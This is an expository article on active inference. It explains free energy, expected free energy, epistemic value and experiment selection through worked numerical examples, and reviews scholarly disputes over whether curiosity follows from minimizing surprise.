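# Epistemic value, the dark room problem and niche construction in active inference

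## Surprise, prediction and the choice of experiments

Active inference is a theory of how agents, such as animals, robots or simulated creatures in a maze, perceive, learn and act. According to the theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings, and it perceives and acts to keep its observations in line with that model. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and collaborators developed the theory from the free energy principle, a broader proposal about brains and living systems. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists many applications, including simulations of reading, eye movements, navigation and addictive choice. Critics doubt that the theory can explain why animals want things or why they explore. Part of the dispute comes from vocabulary, because "surprise", "belief" and "prediction" have technical meanings that are close to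 their everyday ones. For example, a belief in active inference is a probability distribution.

### A model and its arithmetic

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over the hidden states of the world and the observations those states produce. Suppose a heater in the next room is on with probability 0.75, and a sensor reads "warm" 90% of the time when the heater is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Those three numbers fully specify a generative model, and they imply a warm reading with probability 0.7 and a cool one with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule then lets us infer the hidden state from an observation. After a cool reading, the probability that the heater is on drops from 0.75 to 0.25.

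In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) define the surprise of an observation as its negative log probability under the model, −ln P(o). In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, a cool reading has a surprise of 1.20 and a warm one 0.36. An agent with no inner life can have high surprise in this sense.

Entropy is average surprise. The sensor's entropy is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20, or about 0.61 nats, slightly below the 0.69 nats of a fair coin. A sensor stuck on "warm" would have an entropy of zero.

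The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Written D[Q ‖ P], it is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. The divergence of the belief after the cool reading (25% on, 75% off) from the belief before it (75% on, 25% off) is 0.55 nats. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Swapping the distributions generally changes its value, though not in this symmetric case.

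### Free energy as a bound on surprise

To compute the surprise of an observation, an agent has to add up the probability of every hidden state that could have produced it. With one heater that is trivial. With long sequences of states, and actions that influence them, it becomes intractable. Variational free energy gets round the difficulty. It is a number that the agent can compute from any provisional belief Q(s) about the hidden state s:

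F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − ln P(o)

The second part of the formula is the surprise. The first part is a divergence and so cannot be negative, which means that F can never fall below the surprise. The two are equal only when the provisional belief is exactly the one that Bayes' rule would give. In this form the formula is no use to the agent, since it contains the very answer the agent is looking for. But the same quantity can also take another form, using only things the model already supplies:

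F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − average under Q of ln P(o|s)

The first part, complexity, is how far the belief has moved from where it started. The second part, accuracy, is how probable the observation is if the belief is right, and the formula subtracts it. Here are three possible responses to a cool reading, with values in nats.

| Belief that the heater is on | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
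| 0.75 (ignore the reading) | 0 | −1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.25 (Bayes' rule) | 0.55 | −0.65 | 1.20 |
| 0 (certain it is off) | 1.39 | −0.11 | 1.49 |

An agent that ignores the reading adds no complexity to its beliefs but explains the reading badly. An agent that becomes certain explains it almost perfectly but adds too much complexity. The Bayesian belief has the lowest free energy, 1.20 nats, which is exactly the surprise of a cool reading.

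The agent can therefore lower its free energy in two ways. It can change its beliefs, which lowers F from 1.75 to a minimum of 1.20, or it can act to change its observations. If it switches the heater on, the next reading will probably be warm, with a surprise of 0.36 nats. Holding a lamp to the sensor would give the same surprise if it produced a warm reading, because surprise doesn't depend on how the reading came about. There is also a slower kind of belief change. After weeks of cool readings, the agent can revise the model's own numbers, which Da Costa and colleagues call learning and treat separately from inference about the current state.

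### Two meanings of "prediction"

In the heater example, the 0.7 probability of a warm reading was a forecast, but active inference also uses such probabilities as targets. An agent that needs warmth has a model in which warm readings are likely, and it acts to make them happen. Da Costa and colleagues call this an optimism bias. An agent's prior preferences are the distribution that encodes what it wants as what it expects to observe.

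This odd-looking move has a biological motive. To stay alive, an organism has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and so on within a narrow range, so the observations typical of a surviving organism are also the ones it needs. If its model gives those observations high probability, avoiding surprise is nearly equivalent to staying alive, and one quantity can govern both perception and action. The move also removes the need for a separate reward signal. Sajid and colleagues turn utilities into preferences with the softmax function, which exponentiates each utility and rescales the results to sum to one. A utility of 2 for warmth and 0 for cold becomes a preference of 0.88 for warm readings and 0.12 for cool ones. They accept that a reward function can be read as a log preference, or the reverse, but argue that the resulting behavior differs. An agent that maximizes reward spends all its time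 in the best state, while one that matches a distribution visits states in proportion to their probability, so the agent in this example would aim to be cold 12% of the time.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, note that agents generally cannot learn what they should do, so the designer has to specify their preference distribution in advance. They say the literature has paid hardly any attention to how this is done. They trained ten agents of each of four kinds to cross a three-by-three grid. Agents with a sharp preference for one particular square at every step all reached the goal from the eighth episode onwards. Agents whose preferences covered only the destination made more mistakes, but they learned more about how moves work in the grid and eventually found all six routes.

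"Prediction" can mean what the agent believes will happen or what it wants to happen. Suppose an agent believes that the next reading will be warm with probability 0.3 and prefers warmth with probability 0.9. A cool reading then has a surprise of 0.36 nats under its beliefs, which is unremarkable, but 2.30 nats under its preferences. Saying that the agent "minimizes surprise" therefore means little unless we specify which distribution we use to calculate the surprise.

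Authors differ on whether active inference keeps preferences separate from predictions. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, give the preference distribution its own symbol and state that it is distinct from the generative model. Torresan and colleagues likewise distinguish a predicted distribution, which the agent updates and which varies with the plan, from a preference distribution, which is the same for every plan. But Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, describe active inference as merging the two into a single reference function, against which the agent minimizes free energy. They found two main ways of doing this in the literature and argue that neither follows from first principles.

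Some proponents of active inference as a theory of the brain go further and reject the distinction between desires and beliefs. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark wrote in 2020 that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that the two have opposite directions of fit. A belief should change to fit the world, whereas the world should change to fit a desire. They use the example of reaching for a mug. On the theory, the brain predicts that the hand is already on the mug, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction comes true. The brain must give this prediction more weight than the evidence of the senses, which would otherwise correct it. Giving more weight to one means giving less to the other, so a single prediction cannot both register that the hand is still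 at one's side and drive it towards the mug. Yet people do monitor their own movements, and they correct a reach when something knocks it off course.

Defenders have answered the objection in more than one way. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, hold that certain predictions, or "first priors", take priority over the rest and play the role of desires. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, calls the dichotomy unnecessary and treats desire as one more inference, starting from the agent's own emotional state. The objection seems strong against a brain that has only one kind of prediction, but it has much less force against the planning models, which separate forecasts from preferences from the start. Those models escape the objection by bringing back something very like a desire, so any claim that their behavior follows from prediction alone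 needs checking.

### Choosing experiments

Someone planning an experiment is in a similar position to the agent with the heater. Each has a model of how observations depend on a hidden fact and must choose what to observe next. An experiment selector is a system that makes this choice. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that seeks the observations that best separate competing hypotheses, and they relate this to the theory of optimal experimental design.

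Much of that theory goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), he applied Shannon's entropy to what an experimenter knows before and after seeing the data. The information in a result is the drop in entropy from the earlier belief to the later one. Since nobody knows the result in advance, an agent choosing an experiment averages this drop over the results possible under the model to get the expected information gain.

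One reading of the sensor can be treated as an experiment on the heater. Before the reading, the entropy of the belief about the heater is 0.56 nats. A warm reading cuts it to 0.15. A cool reading leaves it at 0.56, because it reverses the belief from 75/25 to 25/75, which is equally uncertain. The probability-weighted average reduction is 0.29 nats, to which the cool reading contributes nothing. If each result is scored instead by the divergence of the new belief from the old, the cool reading is worth 0.55 nats and the warm one 0.17, but the weighted average is still 0.29. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) gives both versions, along with a third that treats the same quantity as the mutual information between the result and the unknown.

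Lindley applied his measure to problems where the aim is to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision, and it includes no prior preference for some results over others. *Active Inference with People* (2026) adds such a preference by choosing experiments according to their expected free energy, the score that active inference gives to plans. In this setting, the score combines expected information gain with the preference. Both methods rely on the experimenter's model, and Rainforth and colleagues warn of serious failures when no setting of the model's parameters matches reality.

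Most experiments belong to a series, and the simplest way to run a series is to choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain, update on the result, and choose again. This one-step objective is called greedy or myopic because it treats each experiment "as if it was the last one" (*PASOA*, 2024). A campaign-level objective instead scores a whole rule for choosing experiments by the total information it is expected to yield over all the steps. Rainforth and colleagues show that this total equals the sum of the expected gains at each step. Taking the largest gain at each step may still not give the largest total, because an early choice affects what later experiments can reveal.

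Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, simulated a vehicle that takes two measurements to locate the source of a contaminant plume while the wind carries the plume to the right. The greedy rule sent the vehicle left, towards the best immediate reading, and the vehicle then had to turn back and chase the plume. The look-ahead rule generally sent the vehicle right at the start, so it was in position when the plume arrived. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the average reward was 0.15 with the look-ahead rule and 0.07 with the greedy rule. The reward included a penalty for movement, so the gap reflects both wasted travel and lost information.

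Looking ahead takes more computation, and *PASOA* reports that it does not always perform better. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) points out that greedy selection also suits a laboratory that does not know how many experiments it will get to run. Both approaches remain in use. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) measures each experiment in Lindley's way, but favors maximizing the cumulative gain across the sequence.

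An active inference agent has preferences, which Lindley's experimenter does not, and its actions cause much of what it observes. Does such an agent hide in a dark room, or anywhere else so predictable that its surprise stays low? Does it explore, and if so, does exploration follow from minimizing surprise or from a term added to the theory? Does it change the world to suit its model, as animals do when they dig burrows and build nests (biologists call this niche construction), or as someone does by holding a lamp to the sensor?

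## How the formula rewards information

Variational free energy scores an agent's beliefs against an observation it already has. The observations a plan would lead to haven't arrived yet, so active inference scores plans by their expected free energy, G, where lower is better. Friston and several collaborators built a theory of choice on this quantity in 2015. Their G includes a term that rewards information, so an agent with nothing else at stake explores until it has nothing left to learn.

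### From an observation to a forecast

A policy π is a sequence of actions the agent is considering, or a single action if there is only one future time step. The agent has a forecast Q(s|π) of the hidden state that would follow, and its model gives the probability P(o|s) of each observation in each state. Multiplying the two gives a joint forecast of states and observations, and summing that over states gives Q(o|π), the probability of each observation under the policy. The agent can also work out Q(s|o,π), the belief it would hold about the state if it saw o. These are all current beliefs. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* points out that G is the free energy of current beliefs about the future, not of future beliefs.

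Both formulas for variational free energy are rearrangements of one expression, the average under Q of ln Q(s) − ln P(o,s). Three changes turn it into G:

- The agent averages over observations as well as states, because it doesn't yet know what it will see.
- It factors P(o,s) into P(s|o) times P(o), and replaces P(o) with its prior preferences, C(o).
- It replaces the exact posterior P(s|o) with Q(s|o,π), the belief it would actually compute. This is an approximation, and it is harmless only if the two match.

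The result is

G(π) = average of [ln Q(s|π) − ln Q(s|o,π) − ln C(o)]

where the average runs over the joint forecast. Researchers dispute whether an agent that minimizes surprise has to make these particular changes, but what follows from them is plain algebra.

### Two ways to split the score

For any one observation, averaging the first two logarithms over states gives minus the divergence of the new belief from the old one. So G can be written as

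G(π) = − average over o of D[Q(s|o,π) ‖ Q(s|π)] − average over o of ln C(o)

The average divergence is the epistemic value and the average log preference is the pragmatic value. Both enter G with a minus sign, so a policy has a low G if it is expected to yield information, preferred observations or both. The epistemic value is Lindley's expected information gain, applied to the hidden state. *The graphical brain* lists several other names for it, including Bayesian surprise and value of information. The last is a little misleading, because decision theorists normally use it for the extra utility that information brings, whereas epistemic value measures the amount of information in nats, whether or not it brings any utility.

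The other split uses Bayes' rule, by which the new belief equals the old one multiplied by P(o|s)/Q(o|π). Taking logarithms and rearranging,

ln Q(s|π) − ln Q(s|o,π) = ln Q(o|π) − ln P(o|s)

Put the right-hand side into the definition of G and the beliefs about hidden states drop out:

G(π) = average of [ln Q(o|π) − ln C(o)] − average of ln P(o|s)

= D[Q(o|π) ‖ C(o)] + average over s of H[P(o|s)]

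Here H is entropy. The risk is the divergence of predicted from preferred observations, and the ambiguity is the average entropy of observations given the state. Ambiguity measures how noisy the agent's senses would be even if it knew the state. Every step is an identity, so the two splits always give the same total. Van Oostrum and colleagues prove the same result for whole sequences of future observations.

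It is tempting to pair the terms off, with risk as the pragmatic part and low ambiguity as the epistemic part. That doesn't work. If H(o) is the entropy of the forecast Q(o|π), then

epistemic value = H(o) − ambiguity

risk = −H(o) − pragmatic value

The entropy of the forecast cancels in the total, but it belongs to a different term in each of the two splits. Risk therefore includes a reward for varied observations, and Gottwald and Braun identify this entropy term as the reason the agent tends to match its preferred distribution.

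### Sitting in the dark, looking and watching static

Suppose a hidden state is A or B with equal probability, and the agent has three possible actions. It can sit in the dark, where it always sees "dark". It can look and see "a" or "b", which matches the hidden state 90% of the time. Or it can watch static, which shows "a" or "b" at random. It prefers the three observations equally, with probability one third each.

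The pragmatic value is then ln(1/3), or −1.099, whatever the agent does. If the agent looks and sees "a", its belief in A rises from 50% to 90%, a divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.368 nats. Seeing "b" gives the same divergence, so the average is also 0.368 nats. The dark and the static leave the belief at 50%, so their epistemic value is zero.

| Action | Epistemic value | Pragmatic value | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
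|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sit in the dark | 0 | −1.099 | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 |
| Look | 0.368 | −1.099 | 0.405 | 0.325 | 0.731 |
| Watch static | 0 | −1.099 | 0.405 | 0.693 | 1.099 |

The totals agree, apart from rounding in the last digit. Looking has the lowest G, but active inference agents usually sample their actions with probability proportional to exp(−G). Under that rule, this agent looks 42% of the time and takes each of the other two actions 29% of the time. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) first multiplies G by a precision parameter. With a precision of 10, the agent looks 95% of the time.

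Looking and watching static produce the same forecast, "a" or "b" with even odds, so they have the same average surprise and the same risk. They differ in that the letters depend on the hidden state only when the agent looks. An agent that sought out unpredictable observations would rate the two actions equally, and so would an agent that scored its actions by risk alone. *Whence the Expected Free Energy? (2020)* relates the risk–ambiguity split to KL control, a method that steers an agent towards a target distribution, with ambiguity as the added term. In this example, only the ambiguity term differs between looking, which gives information, and watching static, which gives noise.

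The dark room is also a useful check on the second split. It has no ambiguity, but its risk is high because the agent would see only one of the three things it likes equally. This result depends on the preferences. If the agent instead prefers "dark" with probability 0.5 and each letter with 0.25, the dark scores 0.693 and looking scores 1.018, so the agent does best to stay in the dark. Even a perfect sensor would only bring looking level with the dark. Information about a two-way question can never be worth more than 0.693 nats, the entropy of even odds, so a strong enough preference will always outweigh it. These scores cover one step, so they leave out anything the agent could do later with what it learned.

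The value of looking also shrinks as the agent looks. After one "a", a second look is worth 0.146 nats, and after two in a row, a third is worth 0.021. Once the agent is certain of the state, looking is worth nothing and all three actions score 1.099. Van Oostrum and colleagues' simulated maze agent becomes certain after a single reliable cue. If the state can change, uncertainty and the value of looking rise again over time.

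Epistemic value can also be present without affecting which policy the agent chooses. In a linear-Gaussian model, where observations are a linear function of the state plus normally distributed noise of fixed size, and actions simply add to the state, every action has the same expected information gain. This is because the gain depends only on how uncertain the agent's estimate of the state is, and actions shift the estimate without changing its uncertainty. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, credits the general proof to Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries, and then shows that making the noise depend on the agent's position is enough to restore the drive to seek information. With a predicted variance of 2, the expected gain is ½ ln 3, or 0.55 nats, at a position where the noise variance is 1, and ½ ln(7/5), or 0.17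 nats, where it is 5. The agent then has a reason to move to where its sensor works well, much as a person walks closer to read a sign. Whether an active inference agent seeks information therefore depends on its model as well as on the formula.

### When the posterior is only approximate

The two splits are equal only if Q(s|o,π) is the belief that Bayes' rule would give. This is easy to arrange with two states and three observations, but not with a neural network. Mazzaglia and colleagues explicitly assume that the approximate posterior is close to the true one.

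Suppose the network in the three-action example is overconfident, and moves to 99% after seeing a letter when it should move to 90%. If the agent measures the value of looking by how far its belief would move, it gets 0.637 nats, and G is 0.462. Risk and ambiguity don't involve the posterior, so they still add up to 0.731. The overconfident agent overvalues looking because it counts its own error as information. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, avoid the mismatch by taking every predictive term from one forecast distribution that obeys Bayes' rule, so the two ways of calculating G agree exactly.

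A different gap appears when the designer states preferences over hidden states instead of observations. Da Costa and colleagues treat risk over states and risk over observations as interchangeable if the divergence between the predicted and true posteriors is small. Champion and colleagues show that, in general, the version with risk over states is only an upper bound on G. This bound exceeds G by the average divergence between the posterior the agent forecasts and the one its preferences imply.

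Minimizing the upper bound can favor a different action from minimizing G, although Champion and colleagues remark that minimizing the bound will also minimize G. If the agent's location counts as part of the state, and the agent prefers the three locations equally and has no preference between A and B, its preferences over observations are the same as before, one third each. But the risk over states is now 1.099 for every action, so the actions differ only in ambiguity. The dark scores 1.099, looking 1.424 and static 1.792. The agent therefore sits in the dark under this version of the formula, though it explored under the other, so a claim that expected free energy favors exploration needs to specify the version.

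Preferences over states also limit what the agent can consistently want to see. In Champion and colleagues' example, a sensor is right 60% of the time, and the designer wants the agent to prefer one reading with probability 0.8. No distribution over states can produce that reading more than 60% of the time, so solving the equations gives state "probabilities" of 2 and −1.

### States, parameters and models

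So far the agent has known how its senses work and has been uncertain only about the current state. Friston and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on artificial reasoning, separate three things an agent can be ignorant of: the state s, the parameters θ of its model (such as the reliability of a sensor), and the structure of the model m. Each has its own expected information gain:

States: average of D[Q(s|o,π) ‖ Q(s|π)]

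Parameters: average of D[Q(θ|s,o,π) ‖ Q(θ)]

Models: average of D[Q(m|o,π) ‖ Q(m)]

G subtracts each information gain the designer includes. The gains for states and parameters come from a single calculation, because the information an observation carries about both is the information about the state plus the information about the parameters once the state is known. Friston and colleagues add the gain for models as an extension in this paper.

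Gain about states falls to zero when the agent knows the state, or when no available observation depends on it. Gain about parameters, called novelty, shrinks more gradually and never quite reaches zero. In discrete models the agent keeps a tally of how often each observation has accompanied each state, and novelty shrinks as the tally grows. If an agent doesn't know how often the static shows "a" and starts with a tally of one for each letter, Friston and colleagues' formula gives its first glance at the static a novelty of 0.193 nats. With a tally of ten for each letter, the next glance has a novelty of 0.024 nats, and with a hundred for each, 0.0025.

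This qualifies what the three-action example suggested about noise. Static has no epistemic value for an agent that already knows it is static, but it is briefly interesting to an agent that doesn't. This agent would still look first, for 0.368 nats. A second look is worth only 0.146 nats, so a glance at the static is then the better choice. The agent won't watch the static for long out of novelty, provided its tally keeps growing and its model treats the static as a fixed random process. Some agents lack the novelty term. Mazzaglia and colleagues report that several deep-learning implementations use a single set of parameters and ignore uncertainty about them.

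Gain about models is information about which of several hypotheses about how the world works is true. If two equally likely hypotheses predict different results with certainty, one observation shows which is true, and the gain is 0.693 nats. If they predict the same result, the gain is zero, however uncertain the agent is about which is true. To estimate the gain, Friston and colleagues add the forecast observation to the agent's tallies as though it had happened, and compare the probabilities of the models with and without it. They do this only for the next action, because evaluating a longer sequence would require updating the parameters at every imagined step.

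Their agent can stop looking for evidence about models before it is certain. It adopts the best model once the log odds in that model's favor pass a threshold, for instance 16 nats, or about nine million to one. The designer can then multiply the winning model's tallies by a large number such as 512, which also suppresses novelty. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may adopt the wrong model, but expect this to be rare with a high threshold. No threshold helps if all the agent's models are wrong, because the agent compares them only with each other. It can become certain of the least bad one, and the gain then falls to zero just as it would if that model were true.

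### A bonus or a cost

A divergence between an old distribution and a new one can count for or against a plan. Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, accept that the information terms in free energy models act as exploration bonuses under certain conditions, but offer a complementary reading of them as costs of processing information. This reading comes from the study of bounded rationality, which concerns decision-makers with limited resources. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, had earlier described an agent that trades expected utility against the cost of computation. Without that cost, the agent maximizes expected utility.

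Gottwald and Braun write the trade-off as

expected utility − (1/β) × D[p ‖ p₀]

where p₀ holds the agent's choice probabilities before it deliberates, p holds them afterwards, and a larger β means cheaper deliberation. Suppose warmth has a utility of 2 and cold a utility of 0, the agent starts with even odds of choosing either, and β is 1. If it doesn't deliberate at all, it gets 1.00. If it deliberates until it is sure to choose warmth, it gets 2 minus a cost of 0.69, or 1.31. The best it can do is to choose warmth 88% of the time, for 1.43. Some randomness is worth keeping because removing it costs more than it gains.

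A large change in beliefs lowers G, whereas on the bounded-rationality reading a large change in choice probabilities uses up resources. Both effects can occur in the same active inference agent, because sampling actions in proportion to exp(−G) solves Gottwald and Braun's trade-off when the utility is −G, β is 1 and all actions start with equal probability. In the three-action example, the 0.368 nats gained by looking lower G. On the bounded-rationality reading, the agent still looks only 42% of the time because moving further from equal probabilities would use too many resources.

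Gottwald and Braun also see problems with the cost reading. The cost depends only on where deliberation starts and ends, so it can't distinguish a plan that takes time from one that takes memory or power. Finding the best trade-off is itself a computation, which should have its own cost, and so on without end. They suggest that one way out is to treat the trade-off as a description of how the agent behaves "as if" it were choosing, without supposing that it calculates any of this.

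The two readings predict different behavior when an agent likes every observation equally. An agent that has only utilities and a penalty for processing then gains nothing by moving away from its starting odds. Given a choice between the dark, the letters and the static, it would look at the letters a third of the time. The active inference agent looks at them 42% of the time, and the whole difference comes from epistemic value.

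## Whether curiosity follows from minimizing surprise

Designers of learning agents often encourage exploration by adding a bonus for information to the agent's objective. Proponents of active inference claim that their theory explains curiosity without such an addition, because an agent that minimizes free energy will seek information anyway. If they are wrong, epistemic value may be a well-chosen bonus, but it is still an addition to the objective.

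### The argument from consistency

The usual argument that agents minimize expected free energy is a reductio ad absurdum. According to the free energy principle, everything about an organism changes to lower its free energy, including whatever determines its choice of policy. If an agent expected to follow policies that don't lower its free energy, it would choose those policies, which contradicts the principle. To be consistent with the principle, the agent must expect to keep minimizing free energy. Since it doesn't know its future observations, it has to average over them, and so it minimizes expected free energy.

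Even if we accept every step but the last, "free energy in the future" still needs a definition, and more than one formula fits the description. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that G is not the natural choice. They want the future version to keep two properties of variational free energy. It should be a divergence between the agent's posterior belief and its model, so that lowering it improves the belief, and an upper bound on surprise, so that lowering it keeps surprise down.

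### The free energy of the future

Their candidate is the free energy of the future. It takes the formula for variational free energy, makes it depend on a policy, and averages over the observations the agent expects. Let P̃(o,s) be the agent's model with its preferences built in, that is, C(o) multiplied by the exact posterior P(s|o,π). Then

free energy of the future = average of [ln Q(s|o,π) − ln P̃(o,s)]

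expected free energy = average of [ln Q(s|π) − ln P̃(o,s)]

The formulas differ only in their first term. The free energy of the future uses the belief the agent would hold after the observation, and the expected free energy uses its forecast from before. The difference between those two terms, averaged, is the expected information gain, so

G = free energy of the future − expected information gain

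Millidge and colleagues conclude that the reward for information comes from the way G is defined and not from variational inference. They also split their own quantity into the accuracy and complexity parts familiar from variational free energy:

free energy of the future = − average of ln P̃(o|s) + expected information gain

G rewards the complexity term, averaged over future observations, but this objective penalizes it. The agent it describes therefore pursues its preferences while exploring as little as possible.

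That description is too strong when inference is exact. Q(s|o,π) then equals P(s|o,π), the two cancel, and what remains is

free energy of the future = − average of ln C(o)

This is the expected cost, or pragmatic value with its sign reversed. In the earlier example, where the agent could sit in the dark, look or watch static and liked all three observations equally, every action scores 1.099. Looking adds 0.368 nats of complexity but lowers the accuracy part by the same amount, from 1.099 to 0.731, so the agent has no reason to seek or avoid information.

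Aversion does appear when inference is approximate. The free energy of the future is then the expected cost plus the average divergence of the agent's belief from the correct belief. The overconfident network from the earlier example adds an error of 0.071 nats, so looking scores 1.170 and the dark is better. Under G, the same error made looking more attractive.

The agent also prefers the dark when the designer states preferences over hidden states instead of observations. P̃ then uses the real likelihood, P(o|s), and accuracy no longer offsets complexity. With equal preferences over the three locations and over A and B, the dark scores 1.099, while looking and static both score 1.792. This agent avoids anything it can't predict, even if it is informative.

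The formulas also differ on the second requirement, an upper bound on the expected cost. The free energy of the future meets it because it adds a quantity that is never negative to the expected cost. With exact inference, G subtracts such a quantity, so it is a lower bound, and minimizing it doesn't necessarily keep the expected cost low. Suppose the agent prefers "dark" with probability 0.4 and each letter with probability 0.3. The expected cost is 0.916 in the dark and 1.204 when looking. Subtracting the 0.368 nats of information gives looking a G of 0.836, which is lower than the 0.916 for staying in the dark. An agent that minimizes G therefore looks, accepting more expected surprise relative to its preferences in return for information.

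Millidge and colleagues accept that the exchange may be worthwhile. The information gain shrinks as the agent learns, so G approaches the expected cost, and what the agent has learned may help it later. They point out that people who add exploration bonuses by hand justify them in the same way. They dispute the claim that free energy minimization requires G, but they don't argue against using it.

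### Matching the predicted future to the desired one

Some researchers have tried to derive G as a proper bound on expected surprise. Millidge and colleagues examine a derivation that uses the forecast Q(s|π) in place of the usual posterior. It produces the right logarithms but averages them as if observations and states were independent. Reaching G then requires assuming either that they are independent or that the agent's belief is the same before and after the observation. A proof by Thomas Parr relies on the second assumption. Either assumption makes the expected information gain zero, which removes the term the proof is supposed to explain. Millidge and colleagues allow that the second assumption might be defensible in continuous time, once inference has settled, and they leave open whether curiosity has a principled origin there.

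Their own replacement starts from the idea that an agent should act so that what it predicts matches what it wants. They call it the free energy of the expected future:

D[Q(o,s|π) ‖ P̃(o,s)] = average over s of D[P(o|s) ‖ C(o)] − expected information gain

The information term now has the sign required for curiosity, and it is derived from a divergence. The agent predicts with an unbiased model and represents what it wants with a biased copy, which removes the puzzle of how an agent with only a biased model could predict accurately. The formula also reduces to variational free energy once an observation arrives, because the distribution over observations then collapses to a single value. The agent can therefore use one objective for both perception and planning, whereas G applies only to planning.

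The other term on the right equals the expected cost minus the ambiguity, so this objective is G minus the ambiguity. The paper describes the change as a second incentive to explore, which draws the agent towards states whose observations it can't predict. It also says that the agent will show the same epistemic behavior as one that minimizes G, but their behavior differs in the three-action example. With exact inference, the objective reduces to the risk, D[Q(o|π) ‖ C(o)], and looking and static both score 0.405. The objective credits looking with 0.368 nats for its information and static with the same amount for being noisier.

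| Action | Expected free energy | Free energy of the future, preferences over observations | Free energy of the future, preferences over states | Free energy of the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sit in the dark | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Look | 0.731 | 1.099 | 1.792 | 0.405 |
| Watch static | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.792 | 0.405 |

Only the expected free energy distinguishes looking for information from watching random static. A formula with an information term does not necessarily produce curiosity, because its other terms can cancel that term or reward noise equally.

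### Steady states and whole paths

Friston's later work, like Da Costa and colleagues' synthesis, takes a route through physics. A living thing keeps returning to a characteristic range of states, so over the long run it occupies each state with a stable probability P(s), its steady state. Suppose these probabilities also serve as its preferences. Its policies, taken together, must then lead to states in the same proportions, and Bayes' rule fixes the probability of each policy:

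− ln Q(π) = D[Q(s|π) ‖ P(s)] − average of ln Q(π|s)

The divergence is the risk, here defined over states. The remaining part measures how hard it is to infer the agent's policy from the state it reached. If this part happens to equal the ambiguity, the right-hand side becomes the version of G with preferences over states. A policy's probability is then exp(−G), as active inference assumes.

A steady state alone doesn't make the two equal. In the three-action example, the agent's location reveals which action it chose, so the remaining part is zero and each action has probability exp(−1.099), or one third. This shows only that an agent that spends equal time in three places chooses them equally often. Substituting the ambiguity would change these probabilities and, as before, favor the dark.

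Friston and colleagues have also developed the argument for whole trajectories, in what they call a path-integral formulation. The identity above still holds if s stands for a trajectory instead of a single state, but the argument still needs an assumption linking the two kinds of uncertainty. Millidge and colleagues raise the more general worry that the steady-state argument obtains G as a special case of the Gibbs free energy, which leaves open why an agent should minimize the Gibbs free energy.

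### Starting again without the principle

Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, derives active inference separately from the free energy principle. The agent has a hidden Markov model, in which a chain of hidden states produces the observations. Its predictions are good if they diverge little from this model. For the past, the divergence is the variational free energy of the observations so far. For the future, it is D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)], the divergence between the agent's predicted distribution over states, Q(s), and the preferred distribution in its model, P(s). This is the joint divergence that Millidge and colleagues proposed, with the preferences on states.

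The appeal is partly computational. Standard algorithms for approximate inference are guaranteed to lower a divergence of this kind at every update, and Kenny shows that expected free energy lacks the form this guarantee requires. But the new objective does not obviously reward curiosity. If the agent prefers all three locations equally, every action in the example gets the same score, 1.099.

Information gain enters only through an inequality:

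D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] ≥ average over s of D[P(o|s) ‖ P(o)] − expected information gain

Kenny reads this as a formal statement of the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, since lowering the left side "can be expected to" raise the information gain. He also warns that it may not, because the relation is an inequality and the other term on the right can change too. The connection is loose in the example with three actions, where the left side, which the agent minimizes, is the same for all three, while the right side is 1.099 for the dark and 0.405 for both looking and static.

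Kenny also traces the standard formula back to its assumptions. Deriving it takes two approximations: that the belief after an observation is close to the belief before it, and that the model's joint distribution is close to the agent's posterior multiplied by P(o). Together they make states and observations independent, which sets the information gain to zero. Without either approximation, the average free energy of future observations is

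G = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] + H(o)

which has the same form as the free energy of the future and gives the example's scores of 1.099, 1.792 and 1.792. Kenny's derivation therefore strengthens the objection. It gives active inference a foundation, but not the one that makes agents curious.

### Building curiosity into the model

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, leave G alone and change the agent's model instead. They multiply the model by a preference distribution over states and by three further factors, which they call epistemic priors:

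- each plan gets a weight of exp(entropy of the states it leads to)
- each state gets a weight of exp(−ambiguity in that state)
- each observation in a state gets a weight of exp(information it gives about the model's parameters)

They prove that the variational free energy of the enlarged model equals the average expected free energy (G) of the agent's plans, plus a complexity penalty for departing from the original model, plus a constant. Planning by expected free energy is then ordinary variational inference. To prove this, they expand the variational free energy, separate out G and the complexity penalty, and choose the priors so that the remainder is constant.

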